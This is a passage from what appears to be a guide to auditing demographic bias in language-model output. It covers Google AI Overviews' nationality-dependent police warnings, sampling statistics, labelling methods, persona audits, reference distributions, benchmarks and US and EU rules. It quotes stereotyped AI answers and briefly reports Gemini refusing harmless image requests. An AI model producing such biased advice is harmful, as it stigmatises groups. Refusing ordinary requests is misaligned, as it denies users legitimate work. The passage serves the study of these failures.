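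For *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice"*, Tangermann and Christian (2026) followed up a Reddit user's report and got similar results. Their search for "I'm alone with an African" returned advice to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call emergency services if the user felt unsafe. According to the same answer, being alone with another person is a concern only if the user feels threatened.

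The best-known French example came from a comedian, Alicia C'est Tout, who compared an Italian with an Algerian. Saliou (2026), in *Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude présentent des biais racistes*, quotes both answers. The answer about the Italian recommended enjoying the Italian charm but also listening to one's intuition if one felt unsafe. The answer about the Algerian gave the police number in its second sentence. The contrast is stark, although both answers raised safety. Hajdari's summary mentions the Italian's charm and "animated conversation" but leaves out the safety advice, so an auditor who had only the summary would have recorded a warning only for the Algerian.

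Some searches didn't fit the pattern. Hajdari reports that a search about a Haitian led to a reply that nationality made no difference. Mitra (2026), in *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, reproduced the warning for a Muslim but not for a Christian or a Hindu, and noted that other users had reported similar warnings for other religions. Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* reports on screenshots that compare a Muslim with an Israeli. The pair is badly matched because one word refers to a religion and the other to a nationality, so a difference could come from either.

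Users had begun testing the searches by 20 August, though reports disagree about the dates. Hajdari writes that they had been testing since 23 August, the day the French video appeared, but also dates Google's public reply to 20 August. Tangermann and Christian also published on 20 August, and Mitra came across an Instagram post about the Muslim search that evening.

The end is harder to date. Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026) describes the nationality answers as neutral by 23 August. Yet on 25 August *Avec un Marocain, Google conseille la police* (2026) reported that a search about a Moroccan brought up emergency numbers, while the same sentence about a Spaniard brought up a friendly meeting. Hajdari reports that HuffPost had found by 26 August that the old prompts now led to generic replies or requests for context. These accounts may all be accurate, because the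 Moroccan example came from AI Mode, Google's conversational search, not AI Overviews, and Google may have changed the answers at different times in different products and languages.

Google replied on X that the results were not what they should be and promised improvements. It also said that answers depended on the exact search and that the problem wasn't specific to any one group. According to Shopifreaks, Google told Futurism that the word "alone" had triggered the warnings, and even a search naming the city of Virginia Beach drew one. That may explain why safety advice appeared, but not why the answer about a Briton mentioned tea, since that search also contained "alone".

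Saliou, writing for the French outlet Next, extended the test to the Gemini chatbot, ChatGPT and Claude. All three favoured the Western nationalities tested over several African ones, to varying degrees, and all three described Roma people as dangerous. Hajdari adds that only Gemini responded to the bare statement, while the other two needed it rephrased as a question. Each chatbot's answers can therefore be compared across nationalities, but ranking the three chatbots would mix bias with the effect of the wording.

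Screenshots like these can't establish how often a warning appears, because Google's answers to the same question vary. Common Sense Media's *Google’s AI Search is failing kids* reports materially different AI Overviews 43% of the time when its testers repeated one history question. Suppose that 30% of answers contained a police number whatever the nationality. A user who ran one search about an Algerian and one about an Italian would then see the warning only for the Algerian in 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of attempts. If many people ran such searches and shared only the striking pairs, a feed could fill up with these screenshots.

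Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the whole episode, because journalists who tested separately found the same kinds of nationality at a disadvantage. An auditor could have settled the question with a small experiment, by running 20 pairs of searches and looking only at the pairs in which one answer had a warning and the other didn't. If there were nine such pairs and the warning was always for the Algerian, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance would be $2\times(1/2)^9$, or about 0.4%.

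Google's AI Overviews draw on web pages, so a difference between two answers could come from those pages rather than the model. The marketing firm Something Inc. describes how users in July 2026 compared Google's answers to "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and the same question about a Black doctor. Google blamed a website for the response, according to the headline of Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response*. To tell whether the pages or the model caused the difference, an auditor would have to supply the same pages for both searches or test the model without search.

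The answers of 26 August may have changed because Google blocked one phrase, not because it removed the bias. To find out, an auditor would need to test new wordings, such as sharing a lift or a night train with an Algerian.

### Running the prompts

Each answer should come from a new conversation, with any memory of earlier chats switched off. Otherwise earlier answers influence later ones, as they did in Seth and colleagues' study of stories about Indian rituals.

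An audit of a product should use the product's default settings, because most people use them. The same model can behave differently in a chatbot app and through the programming interface that developers use, since the app adds instructions that the user doesn't see. The auditor should record the model version, date, country, language and sampling settings. Without such a record, nobody can tell whether Google's neutral answers of 23 August and its warnings of 25 August came from a change over time or from two different products.

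Choosing whether to ask for a story or a form is harder. A form with an ethnicity field yields a label every time, but the field draws attention to ethnicity and may change what the model writes. A story is closer to ordinary use but often leaves the character's race unstated, and the gaps aren't random. Suppose a model, like many novelists, mentions race mainly when a character isn't white. Of 1,000 stories, 200 mention race, and in 150 of those the character is Black. The share of Black characters is 75% among the labelled stories but could be anything from 15% to 95% over all 1,000, so an audit that reports only the 75% is misleading.

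A compromise is to ask the model for the story first and the form afterwards, so that the form can't influence the story. When filling in the form, the model can still add an ethnicity that no reader would have found in the story, so the auditor should keep "not stated" as an option.

Several wordings of a prompt are better than one, because readers want to know how a model portrays nurses across different requests, such as for a nurse, a story about a nurse or a sample profile for a nursing course. The number of wordings also matters more for precision than the number of answers.

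### How many answers are enough

For $n$ independent answers in which a group's share is $p$, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a group appears in 50% of 1,000 answers, the 95% margin of error is 3.1 percentage points. For the difference between two models with 1,000 answers each and shares near 50%, it is 4.4 points. If a group never appears in 1,000 answers, its true share is probably below 0.3%.

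Answers to the same prompt aren't independent evidence about prompts in general. The person in the answer may be a woman 65% of the time with one wording and 35% with another, and you can't tell from a thousand more answers to either what would happen with a third. The within-prompt correlation, $\rho$, measures this dependence as the fraction of the total variation that comes from differences between prompts. If the average share of women is 50%, a $\rho$ of 0.1 means that the shares for individual prompts typically differ from the average by about 16 percentage points.

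If each prompt has $m$ answers, the total is worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. For 100 answers to each of 10 prompts and a $\rho$ of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, and the 1,000 answers are worth about 92.

| Prompts × answers per prompt | Total answers | Worth, at $\rho=0.1$ | Margin at a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
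| 100 × 10 | 1,000 | 526 | ±4.3 points |
| 10 × 100 | 1,000 | 92 | ±10.2 points |
| 10 × 1,000 | 10,000 | 99 | ±9.8 points |

With 10 prompts, collecting ten times as many answers hardly helps, because the answers can never be worth more than the number of prompts divided by $\rho$, here 100 independent answers. An auditor who can collect 1,000 answers should therefore spread them over many wordings, as long as a user might plausibly type each one. The correction doesn't apply when only one exact prompt matters, for instance because a company has built it into its software.

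Asking for many people in one reply causes a different problem. A model may put exactly ten women in every list of 20, whereas the number would vary if it chose each person independently. Such lists don't show how often the model would choose a woman when a user asks for one person.

### Deciding who is in the text

Once a model has answered, a person or a program has to label the people in its answers. Profiles with gender and ethnicity fields still need this step, because models fill in the fields in very different detail. *When LLMs Imagine People* (Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost, 2026) collected 10,000 personas from each of 12 models. GPT-5 used 1,128 different ethnicity labels and 23 gender labels, while Mistral-medium used 18 and 3. To compare the models, the researchers merged all the ethnicity labels into six categories and the gender labels into three.

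Merging labels discards the most information from the model whose answers are most detailed. A character with two ethnicities has to go under one of them or into a mixed category, where someone Black and Korean counts the same as someone white and Cherokee. An auditor can limit this loss by publishing the original labels with the merged ones, as Cao and colleagues plan to, so that others can regroup them.

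In stories, the usual clue to gender is pronouns. Lum and colleagues counted them, which works when a bedtime story has one main character. With several characters, the auditor needs *coreference resolution*, software that works out which words refer to the same person. In "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", a program that has learned the stereotype that nurses are women may attach "she" to the nurse, and so produce the same skew that the audit is looking for. Pronoun methods also tend to miss non-binary characters, because a program can easily mistake a singular "they" for a group of people, and a count of "he" and "she" ignores it. First-person stories may contain no gendered pronouns at all.

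Auditors often resort to names to label characters by race. Tables based on census or voter records show what share of the people with a given name belong to each racial group. Suppose that 55% of the people with a certain surname are white, 40% are Black and 5% belong to other groups, and that a model gives the surname to 100 characters. Assigning each character to the most probable group makes all 100 white. Adding up the probabilities gives 55 white and 40 Black characters. Neither method uses the text of the stories, which may describe all 100 characters as Black.

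Adding up the probabilities for each group gives better totals than assigning each name to its most probable group, but it assumes that a model distributes names as a real population does. Models don't, as their frequent use of Elias and Elara shows. Both methods also miscount mixed-race people. They are rarely the largest group for any name, so the most-probable rule removes almost all of them, while adding up probabilities gives them the same few percent whatever the model wrote. A table of American names is also unreliable for labelling characters in Lagos.

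A second language model can read each story and fill in a form about the characters. It can use clues that the other methods miss, such as a wedding ritual or a remark about a grandmother's village, but it can also guess. If it labels a housekeeper called Maria as Hispanic when the story doesn't state her ethnicity, the audit measures the labelling model's assumptions along with those of the model under test. Such guesses are easier to catch if the labelling model has to quote the words that justify each label and answer "not stated" when there are none, though labelling models make other errors too.

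Whatever the method, the auditor should check it by hand on the texts under study. A program that does well on news articles may do badly on stories about lighthouse keepers. Let $s$ be the fraction of a group's members whom the method recognises, and $c$ the fraction of everyone else whom it correctly leaves out. If the group's true share is $p$, the measured share will be

$$p_{\text{obs}}=s\,p+(1-c)(1-p)$$

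For a group with a true share of 1%, a method with $s=0.9$ and $c=0.98$ gives 2.9%. More than two-thirds of the people it puts in the group don't belong there, even though each individual error rate looks tolerable. Solving for $p$ corrects the estimate:

$$p=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-(1-c)}{s+c-1}$$

This needs accurate values of $s$ and $c$, but a random sample of 300 stories would contain only about three members of such a group. The auditor should therefore hand-check extra texts that seem likely to include them, and allow for that oversampling when estimating the error rates. If the labelling scheme has no category for the group, $s$ is zero and no formula helps.

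### The Persona Brainstorm Audit

Cao and colleagues combine most of these steps in a procedure they call the Persona Brainstorm Audit. They tested nine OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and three from the French company Mistral. Using a prompt that begins "Brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles", they asked for each person's name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest in a machine-readable format. They set the temperature to 1 and repeated the request until they had 10,000 personas per model. They then removed duplicates, had GPT-5 merge the labels into broader categories and had people check the result.

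They then paired each of the four identity fields (name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation) with each of the four social ones, which gives 16 tables per model. For each table they calculated *Cramér's V*, a measure of how closely two sets of categories are associated:

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,\min(k-1,\ r-1)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of personas, $k$ and $r$ are the numbers of categories in the two fields, and $\chi^2$ is the sum of $(\text{actual} - \text{expected})^2/\text{expected}$ over all cells of the table, where the expected count is the one we would see if the fields were unrelated. If 70 of 100 women are in care work and 30 in technology, and the figures are reversed for 100 men, the expected count in every cell is 50, so $\chi^2 = 4\times 20^2/50 = 32$ and $V=\sqrt{32/200}=0.4$. A $V$ of 0 means that gender and job are unrelated, and 1 means that the association is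 as strong as possible.

The same value of $V$ counts as a larger effect in a bigger table. For example, when the smaller field has four categories, any value above 0.29 counts as very high. Cao and colleagues therefore rescale the values so that a score above 1 means "very high" in any table.

Newer models did not score better. GPT-4o had the lowest average (0.678), while GPT-4.1 mini (0.969) and GPT-5 (0.950) had the highest. Gender was strongly associated with occupation and interests, but weakly to moderately with education and social class. Lesbian, gay and bisexual personas clustered in creative jobs. Among non-binary personas, 57% of Mistral-medium's worked in creative and design jobs, and 41% of GPT-5 mini's worked in IT and software.

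Sexual orientation had a fairly weak association with social class overall, but six of the models, including GPT-5, often made bisexual men lower-class, while spreading gay and heterosexual men more evenly across classes. Analysing gender and orientation separately would not have revealed this pattern.

A score of zero would mean that jobs in the answers had nothing to do with identity, so a model that reproduced the real workforce exactly would score above zero. A single score can also hide an improvement in one occupation. GPT-5 made 86% of its nurses women and GPT-4.1 nano made all of them women, but GPT-5 has the slightly higher score for gender and occupation (1.066 against 1.006).

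The scores for names are the highest but the least reliable. Even when two fields are unrelated, random variation raises $V$ to roughly $\sqrt{(L-1)/n}$, where $L$ is the number of categories in the larger field and $n$ is the number of personas. For 3 genders and 18 occupations in 10,000 personas, that is about 0.04. The name tables cover only the 50 most common names, and if 2,000 of a model's personas had one of those names, chance alone would produce a $V$ of about 0.16. When Cao and colleagues varied the sample from 5,000 to 20,000 personas, the scores for name and occupation were the least consistent across sample sizes, as expected if chance contributed to them. Shuffling the occupations at random and recalculating $V$ would show how much of each score is due to chance.

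The audit also can't show which identities a model gives people by default. Its prompt calls for diverse people, 20 at a time, so the overall shares of women or of Black people mostly reflect how a model interprets "diverse". Removing duplicates also hides how often a model repeats itself, which would matter in an audit of defaults. Mistral-medium produced 2,060 duplicates and GPT-5 only 3.

Changing the prompt can change how models rank in an audit. For gender and occupation, Cao and colleagues found the same ranking of models at every sample size, a rank correlation of 1. When the prompt told the models to act as an expert in user research, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.94. When it asked them to avoid stereotypes and represent many kinds of people, the correlation was −0.03, so the original ranking did not indicate which models would score well. Cao and colleagues consider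 the method robust to changes in the prompt because average scores didn't fall significantly, but someone choosing a model by its audit score would need to run the audit with the prompt they intend to use.

The significance tests don't rule out an effect of the expert role either. Cao and colleagues describe them as tests for a *reduction* in bias, which suggests that they are one-sided. In a one-sided test, a p-value close to 1 points to a change in the opposite direction, so the p-value of 0.997 for ethnicity and interests would mean that the association became stronger when the models played the expert.

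## Deciding what the output should be compared with

An auditor who counts 20 women among 100 generated engineers can't tell whether the output is skewed without deciding how many women there should have been, which is partly a moral question. The auditor could use the share of women in the actual engineering workforce, which accepts the world as it is as the standard, or an even split, which may never have existed in practice.

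Suppose all 100 profiles state a gender, and 4 of the 20 women and 40 of the 80 men lead a team. The table shows how this set scores against five standards, using made-up figures for the workforce and for human writers.

| Standard | Target | The 100 profiles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the workforce | 16% women | 20 women | Passes (the gap could be chance) |
| Equal shares | 50% women | 20 women | Fails, 30 too few |
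| Identical treatment | Women and men lead teams equally often | 20% of women, 50% of men | Fails |
| Match human writers | 10% women | 20 women | Fails, 10 too many |
| Leave gender unstated | No genders | 100 genders | Fails |

The same output has far too few women by one standard and twice as many as it should by another. Where it does pass, the pass is weak evidence, because 20 women in 100 profiles is consistent with any workforce that is between about 13% and 29% women. Some of the standards also conflict. If women in the real workforce lead teams less often than men, profiles that reflect this will fail the test of identical treatment.

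### Real populations or equal shares

Matching a real population lets anyone check the figures. It is the natural choice when personas stand in for real people. For example, a transport agency that uses generated passengers to plan a bus route will plan badly if a fifth of its real passengers are over 70 but hardly any of the generated ones are.

An auditor still has to choose the population. The housekeeper prompt specified the United States, but a request for "an engineer" doesn't specify a country, so the auditor could reasonably use engineers in the user's country, engineers worldwide or recent graduates. Official statistics may also lack a category for some groups, such as non-binary people.

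Matching real shares also preserves the effects of past exclusion. If employers kept women out of engineering for decades, a model that matches the workforce will keep presenting engineers mostly as men. Small groups can also disappear from small samples. Even if the model reproduces the population perfectly, a group that makes up 1% of it will be missing from 82% of sets of 20 profiles.

Giving every group an equal share avoids both problems and needs no statistics. It suits fiction better than planning, since few people expect characters in bedtime stories to match the labour market. But the target depends on how many groups the auditor lists, and no number is obviously correct. With six ethnic categories, one of them Asian, equal shares make 17% of the characters Asian. If the auditor splits that category into East, South and Southeast Asian, there are eight categories and the Asian share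 rises to 37.5%.

### The Gemini images of February 2024

The best-known example of the problem with representing groups evenly comes from image generation. In February 2024, Google's Gemini app began generating images of people, and users soon shared historically inaccurate results. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, along with an apparent refusal to draw white people. Google switched off the generation of images of people about three weeks after the launch.

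In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, reasoning that users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning made no exception for requests that clearly shouldn't produce a range. Separately, the model had become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

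In the post, Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, still favours showing a range of people when a user asks for football players, but says the app should follow the prompt when a user asks for "a Black teacher" and be accurate when the request has a particular historical or cultural setting. In effect, the output is compared with something different for each kind of request. The episode is strong evidence against applying one distribution to every prompt, but much weaker evidence against showing a range of people as football players.

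Text raises the same difficulty. A school might want a story about a Viking crew to be both historically accurate and welcoming to every child in the class. Dhingra points out that one request can have several goals that call for different amounts of variety, and that improving a model for one goal can make it worse at another.

### When identical treatment is wrong

Identical treatment is the easiest standard to test because paired prompts need no reference figures. It also guards against the most familiar kind of discrimination, in which a person gets a worse answer because of their race or gender.

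Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that researchers have relied too much on equal treatment of groups as the standard for fairness. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rest on the assumption that a fair model treats groups the same. Yet some differences between groups are matters of fact or law. The military draft in the United States applies to men and not women. A shop that bans headwear can refuse a job applicant's baseball cap, but the law requires it to make reasonable accommodation for a hijab.

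Wang and colleagues call the ability to recognise such cases *difference awareness*. They test it with eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The correct answer singles out one group in half of the questions and treats both groups alike in the other half. Four sets are descriptive, with factual questions about religion, occupations, US law and asylum. The other four are normative, meaning the answers depend on values, and cover harmful assumptions, offensive remarks, affirmative action and cultural appropriation. One question asks whether a Lakota tribal member or a Caucasian American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

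Two scores summarise the answers:

$$\text{DiffAware}=\frac{A}{A+B+C}\qquad\qquad \text{CtxtAware}=\frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

On questions where a difference between the groups matters, $A$ counts how often the model picks the right group, $B$ how often it picks the wrong one, and $C$ how often it answers that there is no difference. On questions where no difference matters, $D$ and $E$ count how often it wrongly picks the first or the second group. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions of each kind, picking the right group in 600 of the first kind and wrongly picking a group in 200 of the second. Its DiffAware score is 600/1,000, or 0.6, and its CtxtAware score is 600/800, or 0.75. Random guessing would score one third on both measures.

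In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GPT-4 and Claude families. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two established tests, BBQ and a test of decisions such as loans and hiring, but they rarely reached 0.75 on the new DiffAware and CtxtAware scores. More capable models tended to have higher CtxtAware scores, but not higher DiffAware scores.

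Across three of the larger models, four prompts telling the model to be unbiased lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. Models that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation switched to the wrong answer that neither gender was. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware, because the models also found differences where none mattered.

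The descriptive results are hard to dispute, but the normative ones partly measure whether a model agrees with the values behind the questions. In the affirmative-action set, a model loses points if it answers that neither Black nor white Americans need extra effort to increase their numbers among management analysts, an answer that many people would defend on principle. Wang and colleagues accept that users may hold other values and generally advise against averaging scores across the eight sets. They also note that multiple-choice results may not carry over to other uses, and that the questions reflect American or Western norms.

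Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models do recognise the differences but default to equal treatment because it is an easier rule. They tested ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna, on the four normative question sets. In their method, a model first decides whether a case calls for equal or different treatment and then answers the question. This produced a higher DiffAware score than all four other prompting methods in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

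That result is less encouraging than it sounds because Llama 3 8B answered "different" in the first step at least 98.9% of the time in every set, although half of the cases called for equal treatment. GPT-5.6 Luna gave that answer for 97% of the affirmative-action questions and 11% of those on cultural appropriation. DiffAware covers only the cases in which a difference matters, so a model that always answers "different" can get a perfect score on it, but its CtxtAware score would be only 0.5.

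Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method moves the shortcut to the first step instead of removing it. When they supplied the correct first-step answer themselves, the final answers hardly improved in two of the four sets. They also limited each answer to a single token, so the experiment doesn't show what newer models would do if they could reason before answering.

### Human writers and unstated identities

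No population figures exist for some subjects, such as the gender of talking bears in stories. An auditor can instead give the same prompt to people and compare their stories with the model's. This shows what the model adds to ordinary human habits. But those habits may be bad, so a model could match human writers exactly and still leave out most of the women.

Leaving identity unstated appears to avoid the problem, because a model that never assigns a gender can't assign the wrong one, and readers can imagine whomever they like. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) examines how this works in practice, using animal stories and a human comparison.

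Six models completed a line about an animal that says it must go somewhere and then arrives, using up to three sentences. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and the destination was a farm, kitchen, river or store. Each model completed every combination 50 times at each of two or three temperatures, for a total of 23,800 stories. Software then identified which pronouns referred to the animal.

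The animal was feminine in only 2.2% of the stories and masculine in 40.6%. In the rest, it was almost always "it" or had no pronoun at all, as in "the pig". In an earlier survey, 1,327 people completed nearly the same line, and they made 13.4% of the animals feminine and 39.9% masculine.

| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
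| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.9% | 13.4% | 25% |

All nine of Mistral's feminine animals were cats. Claude was the only model to write at least one feminine character for every species. GPT-5.1's characters were much more often masculine than those of the older GPT-4o, which Finkley and colleagues take as a sign that post-training plays a part. Temperature and setting had little effect.

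Finkley and colleagues argue that relying on neutrality may make gender bias worse. The differences between models give this only limited support. OLMo 3 avoided gender most often, but when it did assign one, its split was close to the human writers'. GPT-5.1 and Gemini avoided gender least and made nearly all their gendered animals masculine.

The people in the survey wrote only about the river, so the fairest comparison uses only the models' river stories. In those stories, 65.6% of the animals had no gender, 31.6% were masculine and 2.8% were feminine. The models wrote fewer masculine animals than people did, and far fewer feminine ones. If the models had only left out gender more often, for masculine and feminine animals alike, the feminine share would have dropped from people's 13.4% to about 8.6%, so greater neutrality alone doesn't explain the drop to 2.8%.

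The argument is stronger, though, when the animals are considered separately, because the models more often withheld gender from an animal that might otherwise have been "she". People made cats feminine more often than any other animal. In the river stories, the models left 88.6% of cats without a gender, compared with 52.7% for people. For dogs, the figures were 35.9% for the models and 43.3% for people.

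The true feminine share may be lower than 2.2%. In a hand check of 200 stories, the software had wrongly labelled about a fifth of those it marked as feminine, which would lower the figure to about 1.7%.

Despite their neutrality, the models rarely included non-binary characters. The models used a singular "they" in only two stories, once for a human side character. *'Virtually Absent'* (Nield, 2026) reports that people used it in 3% of theirs. Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers use neutrality to suppress known bias, but "it" is also the ordinary English pronoun for an animal, so the models may just be following common usage. In stories about people, by contrast, Chen and colleagues found that recent models wrote mostly about women.

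The human sample has its own weaknesses. The respondents were readers of *The Pudding*, a data-journalism outlet, who answered through social media or email for a chance to win merchandise. Of those who gave their gender, 56% were women. They also saw a slightly different prompt, which disguised the survey's purpose with an introduction about a study from the 1980s. They may not write as children's authors do. Nield cites an analysis of 300 popular children's books in which male animals appeared twice as often as female ones, so about a third of the gendered animals were female, compared with a quarter in the survey and 5% in the models' output. The size of the gap depends on the human comparison, but the models' figure is far below both.

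Finkley and colleagues would prefer models to distribute genders more equally and leave some characters ambiguous. Their reason is visibility, since a child who never meets a female bear in a story gains little from meeting many ungendered ones. That is a good argument for fiction, but it doesn't apply to safety instructions, where the worker's gender is irrelevant and can be left out without losing anything useful.

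An audit of neutral text should report the percentage of characters who are female, both among all characters and among those given a gender. The first figure shows how often readers meet a female character, and the second shows which gender the model assigns more often when it assigns one.

### Matching the comparison to the use

Wang and colleagues found that more than half of 37 earlier benchmarks never specify whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. Most open prompts, such as "The woman worked as", have the same problem. For creative writing, Wang and colleagues recommend tools that let the user decide. Google Translate does something similar when it offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", which doesn't specify a gender. A story app could likewise offer a choice of heroes. Offering a choice would be less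 practical for a company that orders 10,000 personas at once, because somebody would still have to set the proportions.

An auditor should choose the comparison before looking at the results, because otherwise it is too easy to pick the one that gives the desired verdict, as the example of the 100 engineers shows. Reporting a second comparison takes almost no extra work once the labels exist, and sometimes it shows that the moral dispute doesn't affect the verdict. For example, the Hispanic share of Gemini 2.5's housekeepers is far above both the workforce figure and any equal share, so people who disagree about the right target can still agree that the output misses it.

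Results that fall between the two comparisons are harder to judge. If 35 of the 100 engineers a model writes about are women, that is above the share in a workforce with 16% women but below an equal share. People who want stories to describe the present will see this as a distortion, while those who want stories to widen children's ambitions will see it as progress. More data can't settle that disagreement, so auditors should state in their report which view they adopt and why it suits the product.

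### What official rules ask for

Governments could prescribe a comparison for some uses, but the main rules in the United States and the European Union don't specify what share of the people in generated text should belong to each demographic group.

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. It requires them to be truthful when a user seeks factual information, and to be neutral tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order's definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". One of its examples, a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, clearly refers to Gemini's images.

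It is unclear what the order requires when a model invents a housekeeper. A request for fiction doesn't seek factual information, so the first principle may not apply. The second forbids developers from *intentionally* building in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. It may therefore allow an unintended skew but not deliberate tuning towards equal shares. However, the order lets vendors meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing such judgments, for instance in the model's standing instructions or its evaluations.

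In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which explains how agencies should apply the order. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, resources for users and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. The guidance sets no demographic target, and it exempts national security systems. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the Office extends it.

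The order's defenders have a reasonable case. An agency that relies on a model for history or statistics needs accurate answers, and Google's account of the Gemini failure shows that a company's tuning can make a model's answers less accurate. The guidance is also milder than the order's title suggests. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) compares it to how the government would treat high-risk contracts.

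Critics object to the enforcement as well as the politics. Hickok (2026), writing for *Lawfare*, faults the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The order's idea of neutrality is open to dispute, because leaving a skewed default in place is also a choice. A model that gives the answers Wang and colleagues count as correct on affirmative action could well look ideological to an official applying the order.

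The contract terms have changed several times since. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, drafted a standard clause. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the March 2026 draft listed DEI as a forbidden dogma and called for "commercial efforts" to comply. The June draft no longer mentioned DEI but required contractors to ensure compliance. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to that version. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the "unbiased AI principles" among the disputed points.

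*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause mostly drops that term and the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government keeps the right to test models for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content". The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking is still to come.

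The Pentagon's terms are based on the same order but follow it more closely. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a memo of 20 October gives purchasing staff template language for enforcing both principles and calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory.

The GSA clause also requires contractors to report, within seven days, any change that materially increases the bias of a model's output. Suppose an update raises the number of women among 100 generated engineers from 20 to 35. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 15 if the comparison is equal shares, but grows from 4 points to 19 if it is a workforce with 16% women. Unless the contract specifies which comparison to use, the contractor and the agency could disagree about whether the update must be reported.

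The European Union's AI Act regulates data more directly than output. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, Article 10 requires providers to use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose and the people it will be used on. Providers must also examine the data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. Without some record of ethnicity, they could not check a dataset's ethnic balance.

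These duties aren't yet in force. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for other high-risk systems, but left the data requirements for the first group unchanged. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents the amendment as a way to support companies while keeping the law's main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only delays those demands.

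Article 10 at least specifies whom the data should represent, namely the people the system will affect. That is a sensible standard for a hiring tool, and it allows the population to differ by country or trade. But it generally doesn't apply to a chatbot that writes bedtime stories. Even where it applies, representative data don't guarantee representative text, because a model's output can differ from its training data, as OLMo's did.

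## Measuring who appears

An auditor with labelled answers and a reference distribution can calculate how far apart the two are. The usual measures detect different faults and can rank two models in opposite orders, which is easiest to see in a small invented example.

Suppose women make up 15% of the workers in one job, 50% in another and 85% in a third. Two models write many profiles for each job, with these shares of women:

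| Women in the workforce | Model A writes | Model B writes |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 30% | 3% |
| 50% | 65% | 50% |
| 85% | 92% | 97% |

In every job, Model A's text has a larger share of women than the actual workforce. Model B makes nearly all the workers men in the mostly male job and nearly all women in the mostly female job.

### The measures and what each one misses

The *percentage-point gap* is the model's share minus the reference share. Model A's gaps are +15, +15 and +7 points, which average about +12. Model B's are −12, 0 and +12, which average zero, so B gets a perfect score even though it is the more stereotyped model. B still scores better if we ignore the minus signs, with an average gap of 8 points compared with about 12 for A.

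The *representation ratio* divides the two shares instead of subtracting them:

$$R=\frac{\text{share in the output}}{\text{share in the reference distribution}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that a group's share of the generated profiles matches its share of the real workforce. When a group is small, the ratio is more informative than the gap. A fall from 60% to 50% and a fall from 12% to 2% are both gaps of 10 points, but the ratios are 0.83 and 0.17, because the smaller group has nearly disappeared. For very rare groups, the ratio becomes erratic. If one worker in a thousand belongs to a group and three members appear in 1,000 profiles, the ratio is 3, which could easily be chance.

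An auditor can also measure how varied the output is within each job. The *top-1 share* is the fraction of profiles in the single most common group. *Entropy* takes all the groups into account:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

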